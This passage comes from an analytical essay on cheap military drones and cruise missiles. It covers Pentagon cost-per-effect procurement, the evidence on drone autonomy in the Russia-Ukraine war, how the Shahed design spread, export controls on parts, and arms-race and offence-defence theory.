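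This way of counting can also justify very expensive weapons. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air power research group, uses it to defend the F-117 stealth bomber, which cost more than the F/A-18 fighter. In the 1991 Gulf War, attacking three aimpoints with four F/A-18s took 41 aircraft, including escorts and other support, or nearly 14 aircraft per aimpoint. A group of 20 F-117s could attack 38 aimpoints, or about half an aircraft per aimpoint.

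DIU's main difficulty will be measuring the success rate. It asks each company to bring three inert weapons to the test range, and three launches can only give a rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. A weapon with a full cost of $200,000 and a true success rate of 50 percent has a true cost per effect of $400,000, which is below the $500,000 limit. Its measured cost per effect would be $200,000 with three successes, $300,000 with two, $600,000 with one, and undefined with none. It would therefore fail to meet the limit half the time.

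DIU can reduce this problem by using results from elsewhere. It says it is particularly interested in weapons with demonstrated operational performance, and in the first contest it promised the best entrants up to $5 million to supply weapons for further tests by military units. Companies can also fire more of their own weapons beforehand and fix the faults they find, which is easier if the weapons are cheap. With $2 million, a company can launch 40 drones that cost $50,000 each, but only eight that cost $250,000 each. A low price therefore helps a company raise the success rate that the rule rewards, even though the rule is meant to stop buyers from simply choosing the lowest price.

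The formula also depends on what counts as an effect. The second round accepts long-range drones with a payload of 25 pounds but strongly prefers more than 100. If hitting any target counts as one effect, the formula will overstate the value of a drone with a small warhead against a bridge or a hardened shelter. Tests with inert weapons on a range can show whether a drone arrives, but not whether its warhead would destroy anything or how many drones an enemy would shoot down. Russia's cost per jet drone that got through to Ukraine doubled in about two months in 2026, so a ranking based on tests in March could be out of date by summer.

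### Cheaper cruise missiles

The US Air Force is trying to lower the cost of missiles that are larger and faster than most drones. In 2024 the Air Force and DIU chose four companies to build the Enterprise Test Vehicle, a cheap missile-like aircraft for testing designs and components, and planned the first flights for the same year. One of the four, Zone 5 Technologies, also won one of two contracts in 2024 for the Extended Range Attack Munition, an inexpensive air-launched missile intended first for Ukraine. CoAspire, another small company, won the other.

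The Extended Range Attack Munition entered production 14 months after the first contract, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Missile Program Could Pair with Air Force's Affordable Munitions Push*. LUCAS, a far cheaper drone, took 18 months. The two periods may not start from the same point, since the missile's excludes the time before the contract. Still, a cruise missile can be developed about as quickly as a cheap drone when the buyer is motivated and a war creates immediate demand.

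The Air Force now wants to buy similar missiles for itself through its Family of Affordable Mass Missiles programme. It has asked Congress for more than $12 billion over five years for 28,000 missiles, or about $430,000 each. That average may include costs other than the missiles themselves, but it is more than twice the price that Clark and Little gave for the Barracuda. A JASSM-ER, the Air Force's standard long-range cruise missile, can cost $1.5 million.

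The lower price partly reflects a smaller weapon. TWZ's *New RAACM-ER Low-Cost Cruise Missile Features Tomahawk-Like Range* reports that CoAspire made its original missile the size of a 500-pound guided bomb and used 3D printing to lower the cost and speed up production. A JASSM-ER's warhead alone weighs about 1,000 pounds. At these prices, three of the cheaper missiles cost less than one JASSM-ER, but four do not. The cheaper missile is therefore better value if three or fewer can do the same damage, after allowing for those that fail or get shot down. The Air Force still plans to buy the JASSM-ER for the most demanding targets.

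The Pentagon also plans to buy more than 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles over three years, starting in 2027. The agreements begin with rapid experiments and an assessment of each missile's military usefulness, then fix the unit cost for the batches made from 2027 to 2029 (DTR Magazine, 2026). Large orders at fixed prices encourage a manufacturer to invest in a factory, where it can keep any savings it makes. But the manufacturer has much less reason to change a missile that has already passed its assessment, because it would have to pay for the disruption itself unless the Pentagon agreed to a new price. Drone Dominance can replace a supplier at the next round, about six months later, whereas a missile buyer tied to one design until 2029 would have to negotiate each change, even if an enemy learned to stop the missile in its first year.

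## How autonomy and cheap drones spread

An army can change a drone's software without rebuilding a factory, and both armies in Ukraine now use software to do part of the pilot's job. The usual explanation ties this to low prices. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and there are too few good pilots for so many drones. Computers that can do a pilot's work have become cheap, and millions of flights supply data to train the software, which costs almost nothing to copy. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

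### From jamming to autonomy

The effect of jamming is the best documented. Trench Art, a military news site, reports that Ukraine began using AI for terminal guidance in FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and extended it to larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says the country is putting AI into longer-range drones because jamming disrupts satellite navigation and dense air defences make predictable flight paths dangerous.

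Jamming can force a drone to finish its flight without a pilot, but the drone doesn't necessarily have to choose its own target. If the pilot has picked out a tank before the signal fails, the software just has to follow it. A drone needs to choose its own target only when nobody can see the target before contact is lost, for example because the target is moving around far behind the front. At shorter distances, a fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming and leaves the pilot in full control.

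The shortage of pilots is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell automation. The head of Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, told Lawfare that managing 10 to 20 drones at once is nearly impossible without it. But Ukraine doesn't need a huge number of pilots to fly its drones one at a time. It made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or about 12,300 a day. If we assume, for illustration, that a crew launches ten a day, about 1,230 crews could use them all. With three people per crew and three crews taking turns, that is about 11,000 people, in an army of several hundred thousand.

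Skilled drone pilots are probably scarcer than recruits. Hit rates vary greatly between crews, both armies target each other's pilots, and Bondar reports that Russia's volunteer-run drone schools typically teach for two to three months. Terminal guidance software, which handles the hardest seconds of the flight, would let an army use less experienced pilots. That is a reason to adopt it even where there is no jamming.

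Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia minicomputers in Russian drones. The computers cost a few hundred dollars each, and whether that is cheap enough depends on the drone. The table shows how far a $300 computer would have to raise a 20 percent hit rate before the cost per hit began to fall.

| Weapon | Price without the computer | Price increase | Hit rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
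| Early Molniya | $300 | 100% | 40% |
| FPV drone | $500 | 60% | 32% |
| Propeller-driven Shahed | $50,000 | 0.6% | 20.1% |
| Low-cost cruise missile | $200,000 | 0.15% | 20.03% |

A computer this powerful adds a lot to the cost of the smallest drones but very little to the cost of the rest. Simple terminal guidance must need much less computing power, since Bondar reports that every Molniya now in mass production has it, and the first version cost about $300 in total. Expensive weapons had similar functions long before cheap computing brought them to plywood drones. In a November 2026 study, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, a Ukrainian research group and a technology site, point out that Tomahawk missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s.

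The last step, which concerns data, matters most to the question of cheap testing because it is the only way that firing large numbers of weapons could itself speed up autonomy. Ukraine uses its combat data this way. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* describes software learning to recognise Russian vehicles, artillery positions and troop movements, and says that Ukraine is offering its database to allies, including Britain. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in May 2026 that partners could train their models on real data from the war, according to The Insider.

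The claim that many cheap flights produce better software remains conjecture, because nobody has published figures for how much the extra data improves hit rates. It is plausible, since a million flights will show a vehicle in far more kinds of weather, camouflage and smoke than a thousand missile launches. But a reconnaissance drone can film the same vehicles and return, so an army with expensive missiles and a few good cameras could collect much of the same footage. Footage also loses value as it ages. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Institute for the Study of War notes that people generally have to modify and retrain such software for new or complex surroundings.

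Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian developer of this kind of software, told WhoWhatWhy that an update could reach the whole front overnight and bring a massive change in capabilities. An overnight update is plausible if the drones already carry suitable computers, but no published comparison supports the claim about capabilities, and he is promoting the kind of software he develops. He also said that only about 10 percent of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets, which is half the lowest estimate Ukrainian brigades gave outside researchers.

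Software can be copied for free, which helps large buyers more than it helps cheap weapons. Suppose good targeting software costs $10 million to develop. It adds 2 percent to the spending of an army that buys $500 million of weapons, whether those are a million FPV drones or 250 Tomahawks. An armed group that spent $500,000 on a thousand FPV drones could not afford to develop the software, though it might obtain a copy.

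### Who chooses the target

Humans still choose the targets for most drones fielded by late 2026. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. A Russian Lancet operator described an aid called "Ira" that he can switch on for the final approach. By then, Bondar explains, the ground crew has already picked the target from a reconnaissance drone's video.

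Air defence is close to full automation, though a human decision remains. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that a Ukrainian interceptor drone brought down a Shahed in Kharkiv region with 95 percent of the engagement automated, from launch to impact. The manufacturer went from prototype to this combat test in less than a year. Mistakes are less of a worry than in attacks on ground targets, because few civilians fly over a war zone.

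The table shows how strong the evidence is for what humans still do in each case, including the few in which a drone may have chosen for itself.

| System | What a human does | What the software does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones with terminal guidance | Chooses the target | Steers the last part of the flight | Good |
| Standard Molniya (Russia) | Chooses the target | Keeps following it if the link fails | Good |
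| Lancet (Russia) | Chooses the target | Helps with the final approach | Fair |
| Ukrainian interceptor | Clicks once | Does nearly everything else | Official account of one test |
| Longer-range Ukrainian drones | Flies to a target area | Navigates and aims within it | Official, but unclear on who picks the target |
| V2U (Russia) | Launches it on a planned mission | Reportedly searches and selects | Good on the missing link, weaker on selection |
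| Molniya with an AI computer (Russia, July 2026) | Chose a petrol station | Chose what to hit there | Fairly good, but from one side |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Unknown | Selects targets | A minister's statement |
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Switched the drones to this mode | Searched and attacked | One man's account |

The V2U has the longest record. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, partly because of an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But V2Us recovered that June and July still had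 modems, so an operator could have redirected the seven drones. The later examples, which had no modem, are better evidence of autonomy because nobody could have intervened after launch. Even those might sometimes have flown to a fixed location chosen in advance, as an ordinary Shahed does.

The evidence that V2Us cooperate in swarms is even weaker. The drones fly in groups of up to about seven, with distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar suggests that they may recognise each other by these markings, but she presents this as an inference from images.

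Better evidence came from an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that about six Molniyas flew together without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian specialists read the code on one unencrypted computer and said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. In their reconstruction, an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, and the drone then picked out the propane tanks.

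This fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, since the drone selected the object it attacked without further human action. But a person had already decided to attack a petrol station, so the software had much less to decide than if it had searched for targets across open country. The drone also failed, and The Insider reports that it could not get around a building and exploded nearby. Everyone who examined the code worked for Ukraine or with its officials, although the newspaper's reporters photographed the same kind of computer in the wreckage of two other drones.

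The oldest claim, reported in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is that ten drones cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them in a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The only named source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the account. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's description of its drones. Fedorov has since said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

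Both countries are therefore experimenting with autonomous weapons, but neither seems to depend on them. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews before the July attack, and one developer said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. In September 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy, said Russia had moved ahead in AI drones and Ukraine was not yet using them in large numbers. His remarks were reported by RT, a Russian state outlet with good reason to publicise them. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks it is plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will be on one battlefield within a few years.

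### One design in three countries

The Shahed-136 shows how a cheap weapon spreads between states. After Iran introduced it in 2022, Russia bought it almost immediately, then obtained the means to build it. American forces later studied a captured Shahed, and a small company in Arizona improved the design and produced it as LUCAS. The US military first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran.

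| Stage | Date | Price per drone | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran sells to Russia | From 2022 | $193,000 to over $370,000 | Finished drones |
| Russia builds its own | By 2024 | $48,000 planned, about $80,000 in practice | Iranian production technology and expertise |
| The United States copies it | Fielded by December 2025 | About $35,000 | A captured drone, without the maker's help |
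| Russian-made drones reach Iran | Reported in 2026 | Unknown | Finished drones |

The evidence for the last stage comes from reports, cited by Bondar, that Iran used Russian-built Shaheds against the United Arab Emirates. If the reports are right, Iran was importing a drone it had designed, with any changes Russia had made, within four years of exporting it.

Such copying used to be rare for the United States. Horowitz and Kahn say, in an essay reproduced in QOSHE's *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), that the American military has built its own version of a foreign weapon or device only a handful of times in the past 80 years. One was a folding bridge that army engineers copied from Soviet photographs and sketches in the early 1970s. The United States already had the technology to build a Shahed. Its Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone, costs up to $120,000 and flies less than 60 miles.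 The Pentagon thought of such weapons as a complement to artillery, so nobody had asked for one that could fly 1,000 miles. The United States may have benefited most from copying the idea that a slow, simple drone was worth having.

The airframe, the piston engine and the ability to fly to fixed coordinates were easy to copy. Later improvements were harder to copy because they came from combat. After seeing how Ukraine stopped its drones, Russia made them more resistant to jamming and changed their routes. A captured drone reveals the added resistance to jamming but not the new routes. Investigators have also found an Nvidia computer in a Shahed, though the computer alone does not show what the software did. Bondar's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* dates reports of AI in these drones to December 2024.

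Large-scale production has been the hardest thing to copy. Russia aims to build up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day in 2026. Horowitz and Kahn think the United States could reach similar numbers within months if it changed its policies and invested enough. They want several companies to build the same drone, as 18 shipyards built identical Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. This is possible because no company owns the drone's design.

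Their timetable looks optimistic. At $35,000 each, 1,000 drones a day would cost $35 million a day, or nearly $13 billion a year. The $7.7 billion they want the Pentagon to spend on cheap weapons of all kinds would pay for 220 days of that production. American companies have also struggled to build far simpler drones, delivering only 13,440 FPV drones in the five months after the first Pentagon trial.

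### Who gains from cheap drones

Researchers have long disagreed about whether cheap drones help weak armed groups or strong states, and the two sides often look at different machines. Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed have documented many armed groups acquiring drones, often commercial models. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that drones would spread less easily than people feared, because an effective drone force needs an industry to build the machines, an organisation that can use them, and infrastructure such as communications and bases. Both claims can be true, because owning a few drones is much easier than running a campaign with thousands.

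Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new way of fighting spreads faster the less it costs and the less armies have to reorganise to adopt it. Cheap drones remove much of the financial barrier, but armies still have to reorganise to use them. Russia, for example, had to create a training system and then a separate branch of its armed forces for drones.

*Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* argues that drones favour motivated groups over unmotivated ones. A group has to set up a supply chain, assemble the drones, train pilots, keep adjusting to jamming, and coordinate all of this closely. A popular movement can recruit talented people for this work even if it is poor, while a corrupt or complacent army finds it difficult. Vernon's examples include rebels in Myanmar, Azerbaijan, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's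 government in December 2024.

Syria fits his theory, but also the others. HTS was motivated, and the government's army collapsed within days. But HTS had also governed part of north-western Syria for years, which gave it revenue, workshops and a stable organisation, so its success can't show whether motivation or organisation mattered more. Azerbaijan, an oil-rich state that could buy advanced drones from abroad, is an even weaker example.

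Myanmar gives a clearer test because the advantage shifted from one side to the other. Modified commercial drones helped resistance groups capture many army positions in late 2023. The army then acquired large numbers of drones and jammers, and the rebels lost much of their lead. The rebels were presumably no less motivated than before, so the government's money and foreign suppliers seem to have mattered more once it took the threat seriously, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

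The Houthis, a movement from one of the world's poorest countries, have attacked ships and cities hundreds of kilometres away. An American operation against them in 2025 cost almost $1 billion, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Iran supplied the designs, parts and training for the Houthis' long-range weapons. Gilli and Gilli were right that such weapons require an industry, but a group with a generous sponsor can rely on the sponsor's industry. The Houthis also held territory, a coastline and much of the former Yemeni state's military, which most armed groups can't match.

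Mexican drug cartels have little of the broad popularity that Vernon considers important, yet they have taken to drones quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) counts 5 drone attacks by cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the growth in attacks came before those reports. Money and a business-like organisation seem to have been enough for the cartels to adopt drones. Kempkey and colleagues add that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far.

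Autonomy could shift the balance between insurgents and governments in either direction. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* describes advantages for both sides. Insurgents can attack many large, obvious targets, such as government buildings and tanks, and may tolerate mistakes that a democracy would not. Governments can use the same technology to watch smuggling routes and keep their soldiers out of danger. Reliable targeting may also require combat footage that is not public, and the best defences may be too bulky for insurgents who have to hide.

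Autonomy will probably favour states at first, because they have the data and can spread the cost of developing software over huge orders. Vernon expects AI targeting, specialised parts and cheaper interceptors to favour organisations with real factories if the pace of change slows. He notes that Hamas had early success against Israel on 7 October 2023 but lacked the numbers to keep going. An armed group that stole or was given a copy of a state's software could undo part of the states' advantage, because it would get the result of the training without paying for it. A sponsor such as Iran could supply software even more easily than parts, which have to physically cross a border.

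### Controls on parts, chips and research

Governments can try to slow this spread by restricting access to parts. China seems the obvious place to start, because Ukraine relied heavily on Chinese components early in the war and Russia still uses Chinese motors, batteries and jet engines. T2COM (2025), a US Army paper, cites a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Chinese companies also supply Russia with AI software for its drones. China denies giving direct military support.

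Bondar examined 705 processors, memory units and sensors relevant to AI that Ukraine had catalogued from Russian drones by January 2026. American companies made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the parts, but most such parts reach Russia through China and Hong Kong, so China matters more as a trade route for these electronics than as a manufacturer. The figures count catalogued parts, not the quantities Russia bought, and assign each company to the country where it has its headquarters.

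Western sanctions have not cut off this supply. More than four years after the full-scale invasion began, the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried computers that Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that buyers can get them through resale markets. Sanctions may still raise the price, and a large increase could keep AI out of the smallest drones but would make almost no difference to long-range ones. If smuggling tripled the cost of a $300 computer, a $500 FPV drone that hits 20 percent of the time without one would need to hit 56 percent of the time to justify carrying it. A $50,000 Shahed with the same starting hit rate would need only 20.4 percent.

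Controls on advanced AI chips don't cover the computers that run Ukraine's targeting models. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise American policy for measuring a model's danger by the computing power used to train it. Ukraine's targeting models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, and they run on devices with roughly a fourteenth of the power of a leading data-centre chip. A limit low enough to catch them would also cover much ordinary industrial equipment. Gupta and Reddie would instead test what a system can do, based on its data, algorithms and hardware. That would identify dangerous systems more accurately, but customs officers can't check a system's capabilities by inspection, as they can a chip.

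Restrictions seem to work better on parts with few civilian buyers and few makers. Small jet engines are a good candidate, because Russia's dependence on expensive Chinese ones held back its fastest drones for a time. If its leaders chose to, China could restrict those engines far more effectively than the United States can restrict a minicomputer that hobbyists and factories buy everywhere.

The American ban on many Chinese parts in military drones gives a rough idea of how losing those parts affects manufacturers. Deliveries to the Pentagon ran months late and fibre-optic cable became far more expensive, but the companies still delivered thousands of drones. China has also restricted exports of some drones and components since 2023. Ukraine's drone output still multiplied over the next two years, though it might have grown even faster without the restrictions.

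Openly published research is the hardest of these to control. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes how Ukrainian companies build attack drones around free flight-control software written for hobbyists, and how Islamic State used open software with commercial drones for years. The V2U reportedly uses an openly available image-recognition model. Biology preprint servers screen new papers for dangerous content, but robotics has no equivalent screening, and engineers rarely learn about such risks at university.

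Righetti and Boulanin think closing the field would do great damage. They instead propose better education, risk assessments before publication, and options between full openness and secrecy, such as releasing work in stages or only to trusted users. Some companies already forbid customers to arm their robots. There is no evidence yet that these measures slow the spread of weapons, and a licence will not deter an army at war or a terrorist group. No one can recall the flight-control software that thousands of people have already copied. The proposals could be more effective for work that is not yet easy to reuse, such as software for coordinating swarms, where an armed group would still need expert help to turn a published paper into a working weapon.

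## Arms races and stability when designs change quickly

When two armies keep changing their weapons to get past each other, the advantage depends on who responds faster. Suppose an attacker fields a variant that the defender can't yet stop. The defender takes D days to answer it, and the attacker then takes A days to field the next one. Each round lasts A + D days, and the attacker leads for D of them:

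attacker's share of time in the lead = D / (A + D)

| Defender's response (D) | Attacker's response (A) | Attacker leads for |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% of the time |
| 30 days | 15 days | 67% |
| 15 days | 15 days | 50% |
| 15 days | 30 days | 33% |

Cheap testing therefore favours the attacker only if it shortens the attacker's cycle by a larger proportion than the defender's, and there is little sign that it generally does. Interceptor drones cost less than the Shaheds they intercept, so defenders can afford at least as many trials, and every raid gives them free targets to test against.

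Testing is also only one part of each cycle. Suppose both sides need 300 days to field a new engine, including 60 days of testing. If only the attacker halves its testing time, its cycle time, A, falls to 270 days and its share of the lead rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

The leading side rarely has a complete advantage, either. Ukraine stopped 55 percent of Russia's jet drones in late September 2026 and 77 percent two months later. If 45 percent of drones get through while the attacker leads and 23 percent get through otherwise, increasing the share of time the attacker leads from 50 to 67 percent raises the average share that get through only from 34 to 38 percent.

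When both sides change their designs faster, each lead can become too short to use. An army that needs 20 days to gather troops before it can exploit an advantage has ten days left to use a 30-day lead, but a 15-day lead ends before the army is ready. An air force can use its lead on the first night, so short leads should matter more in bombing campaigns than in ground offensives.

The model leaves out one advantage for attackers, who can develop several variants and hold them in reserve, which cheap tests make easier. If the next variant is ready when the defence catches up, A is close to zero and the attacker leads almost all the time until the reserve runs out. A defender can also prepare in advance, but has to guess which variants the attacker will use.

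### Richardson's equations

The timing model says who is ahead, but not how many weapons the two sides will build. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote a pair of equations for that in the 1930s:

change in x per year = ky − ax + g

change in y per year = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the sizes of the two countries' arsenals. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arsenal restrains each country. The terms g and h stand for grievances that would make each country arm even against an unarmed rival.

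The race settles down if ab is greater than kl. If the first country adds one weapon, the second eventually adds l/b weapons in response, and the first then adds k/a for each of those. When the product of the two fractions is less than one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last. Otherwise both arsenals grow without limit.

Low prices could make a stable arms race unstable by weakening restraint. Suppose two identical countries build drones, with k = 0.3 and g = 1,000 drones a year, so each arsenal settles at g/(a − k). Suppose also that restraint comes entirely from cost, so that a falls in proportion to the price of a drone.

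| Price per drone | Restraint (a) | Arsenal of each country | Value of each arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.40 | 10,000 drones | $500 million |
| $40,000 | 0.32 | 50,000 drones | $2 billion |
| $31,250 | 0.25 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A 20 percent price cut makes each arsenal five times as large and quadruples its value. If the price is below $37,500, the arsenals never stop growing, although they grow slowly at first. At $31,250, arsenals of 10,000 drones would take about six years to double.

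Rapid design change has the opposite effect, because old drones lose their value. If 10 percent of each arsenal becomes useless every year, a rises by 0.1 and the race at $31,250 becomes stable again, at 20,000 drones each. If half becomes useless every year, the race settles at about 2,200 drones each. A government that expects this year's drones to be obsolete next year has good reason to build factories instead of a stockpile, but its rival may then react to the factories.

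These numbers are invented, and the evidence for the equations is thin. Richardson's best-known test used the military budgets of two European alliances from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increases fell almost exactly on the line his theory predicted, but there were only four, and many other theories of accelerating growth would also have fitted them. In his model, an unstable race is one in which arsenals keep growing, which does not necessarily lead to war.

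### Races in quality and races in quantity

In *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that races in quantity are more likely to end in war than races in quality. When two countries build ever more of the same weapon, the burden on their taxpayers grows each year, and one side may get far enough ahead to be tempted to attack. In a race for better weapons, each new design makes the older ones obsolete, including the leader's, so the country that is behind gets another chance to catch up. HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every older battleship, including those in Britain's own large fleet, and Germany could then compete on more equal terms.

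Competition in cheap drones has features of both of Huntington's kinds of arms race, in quality and in quantity. Designs change often enough to devalue a stockpile, as in a race in quality. But Russia and Ukraine also compete to make drones by the million, and a factory keeps much of its value when the design changes. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 assessment by RAND that cheaper uncrewed systems may favour "affordable mass" and the industrial powers able to produce it. If leaders come to believe this, they will feel pressure to out-produce their rivals. The competition then looks like a race in the quantity of factories, the kind Huntington would have worried about, as well as a race in the quality of drones.

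The burden on taxpayers should be smaller than in his examples, at least for rich countries. A thousand Shahed-type drones a day would cost the United States about $13 billion a year, a small share of its defence budget. The naval race before 1914 took a much larger share of the British and German defence budgets.

Huntington was also describing peacetime, and he based his argument on only about a dozen arms races since 1840. The drone competition in Ukraine began after the invasion, so it can't show whether such a race leads to war. For peacetime rivals, Kempkey and colleagues cite Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl (2011), who found that arms races are associated with a markedly higher probability of war when the two countries are already long-standing rivals. The United States and China fit that description. But countries that expect a war have a reason to arm, so the correlation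 doesn't prove that arming makes war more likely.

Some analysts doubt that there is an arms race. Paul Scharre, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was growing at far below the abnormal rates seen in real arms races. Drone production has grown enormously since then, but much of it replaces drones that two armies use up every day.

### Whether the technology favours attack

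*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the international relations scholar Robert Jervis, gives the standard account of why the offence-defence balance matters. A country that arms for its own safety can make its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. How serious this problem is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

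| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Most dangerous: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack | Countries alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe |
| They look different | Peaceful countries can show their intentions, but aggressors may still win | Safest |

Small drones mostly belong in the top row, because an army can use the same FPV drone to hold a trench or to attack one. Nets and interceptor drones are easier to recognise as defensive, though good air defences can also protect an advancing army.

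Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that Jervis described the problem as two different games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by arming, whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, it prefers restraint if it expects its rival to show restraint too, so reassurance can solve the problem. Dasdan offers the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as an example of competition overriding attempts at governance, since both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while diplomats were discussing limits. But countries already at war with each other have far less reason for restraint than countries still at peace, so the example is weak evidence about which game peacetime rivals are playing.

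Jervis proposed two tests of whether attack or defence has the advantage. The first, which bears on arms-race stability, is whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second, which bears on crisis stability, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Cheap drones can favour stability on the first test but not on the second. Interceptor drones stop a slow Shahed for less than the Shahed costs to build, but they would be little use against a surprise attack launched from close by.

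The balance may also change as both sides buy more of the same weapons. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks, and found in both cases that rising investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers benefit at first because a defender with few forces leaves gaps, and an attacker with more forces can look for them in more places. The gaps disappear once the defender has enough forces to cover everything.

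Suppose that 100 drone crews can guard an entire front, and that each attack strikes a random stretch of it and succeeds if it meets no crew. Suppose also that both sides expand in the same proportion.

| Defending crews | Attacks | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 2 | 96% |
| 40 | 4 | 97% |
| 80 | 8 | 83% |
| 90 | 9 | 61% |
| 100 | 10 | 0% |

The front line in Ukraine may already be near the bottom of this table, because drones watch nearly all of it. The rest of the country is much larger, and Ukraine can't put interceptors beside every warehouse and power station. The example also doesn't account for attackers concentrating their drones. Sending 50 at one place may overwhelm a crew that could have stopped five, so complete coverage does not guarantee safety.

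The case that cheap drones strengthen defence rests mostly on the ground war. Kempkey and colleagues observe that cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have made massed armoured assaults ruinously expensive, and that a defensive advantage should be stabilising. But the drones' contribution is hard to isolate, because minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in summer 2023, before either side had nearly as many FPV drones as it has now. A government can also do great harm to a neighbour by bombarding it, without taking any ground.

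Kempkey and colleagues call the direction of the balance between attack and defence "genuinely unsettled". That seems fair, because the evidence favours defence on the ground and attack in long-range bombardment, and the next generation of drones could change both. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly, such as the one in Ukraine, speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they consider the resulting increase in the risk of a great-power war uncertain and possibly modest.

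Leaders can also misjudge the balance. Jervis noted that European governments before 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage, when machine guns and trenches in fact favoured defence. If the balance changes every few months, a government planning a war is likely to rely on out-of-date information and may not know that weak defences have since become strong.

### Striking first in a crisis

An arms race can be stable for years while a crisis remains dangerous, because the temptation to strike first in a crisis comes from what an attack could achieve in the first few hours. Each side may strike mainly because it expects the other to. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

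A government might value peace at 100, a war in which it strikes first at 50, and a war in which it is struck first at 40. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability p, waiting is worth 100(1 − p) + 40p, and striking first is better only when p exceeds 50/60, or 83 percent. A new weapon that makes surprise more effective might raise the value of striking first to 60 and lower the value of being struck first to 10. The threshold then falls to 40/90, or 44 percent, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to start a war.

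Recent attacks show that small drones can have this effect when hidden near their targets. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Even the lower figure is remarkable, because Russia no longer makes some of these bombers and the drones cost very little by comparison. Two weeks later, according to Israeli officials, Israel opened its air campaign against Iran partly with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country to attack air defences and missile launchers.

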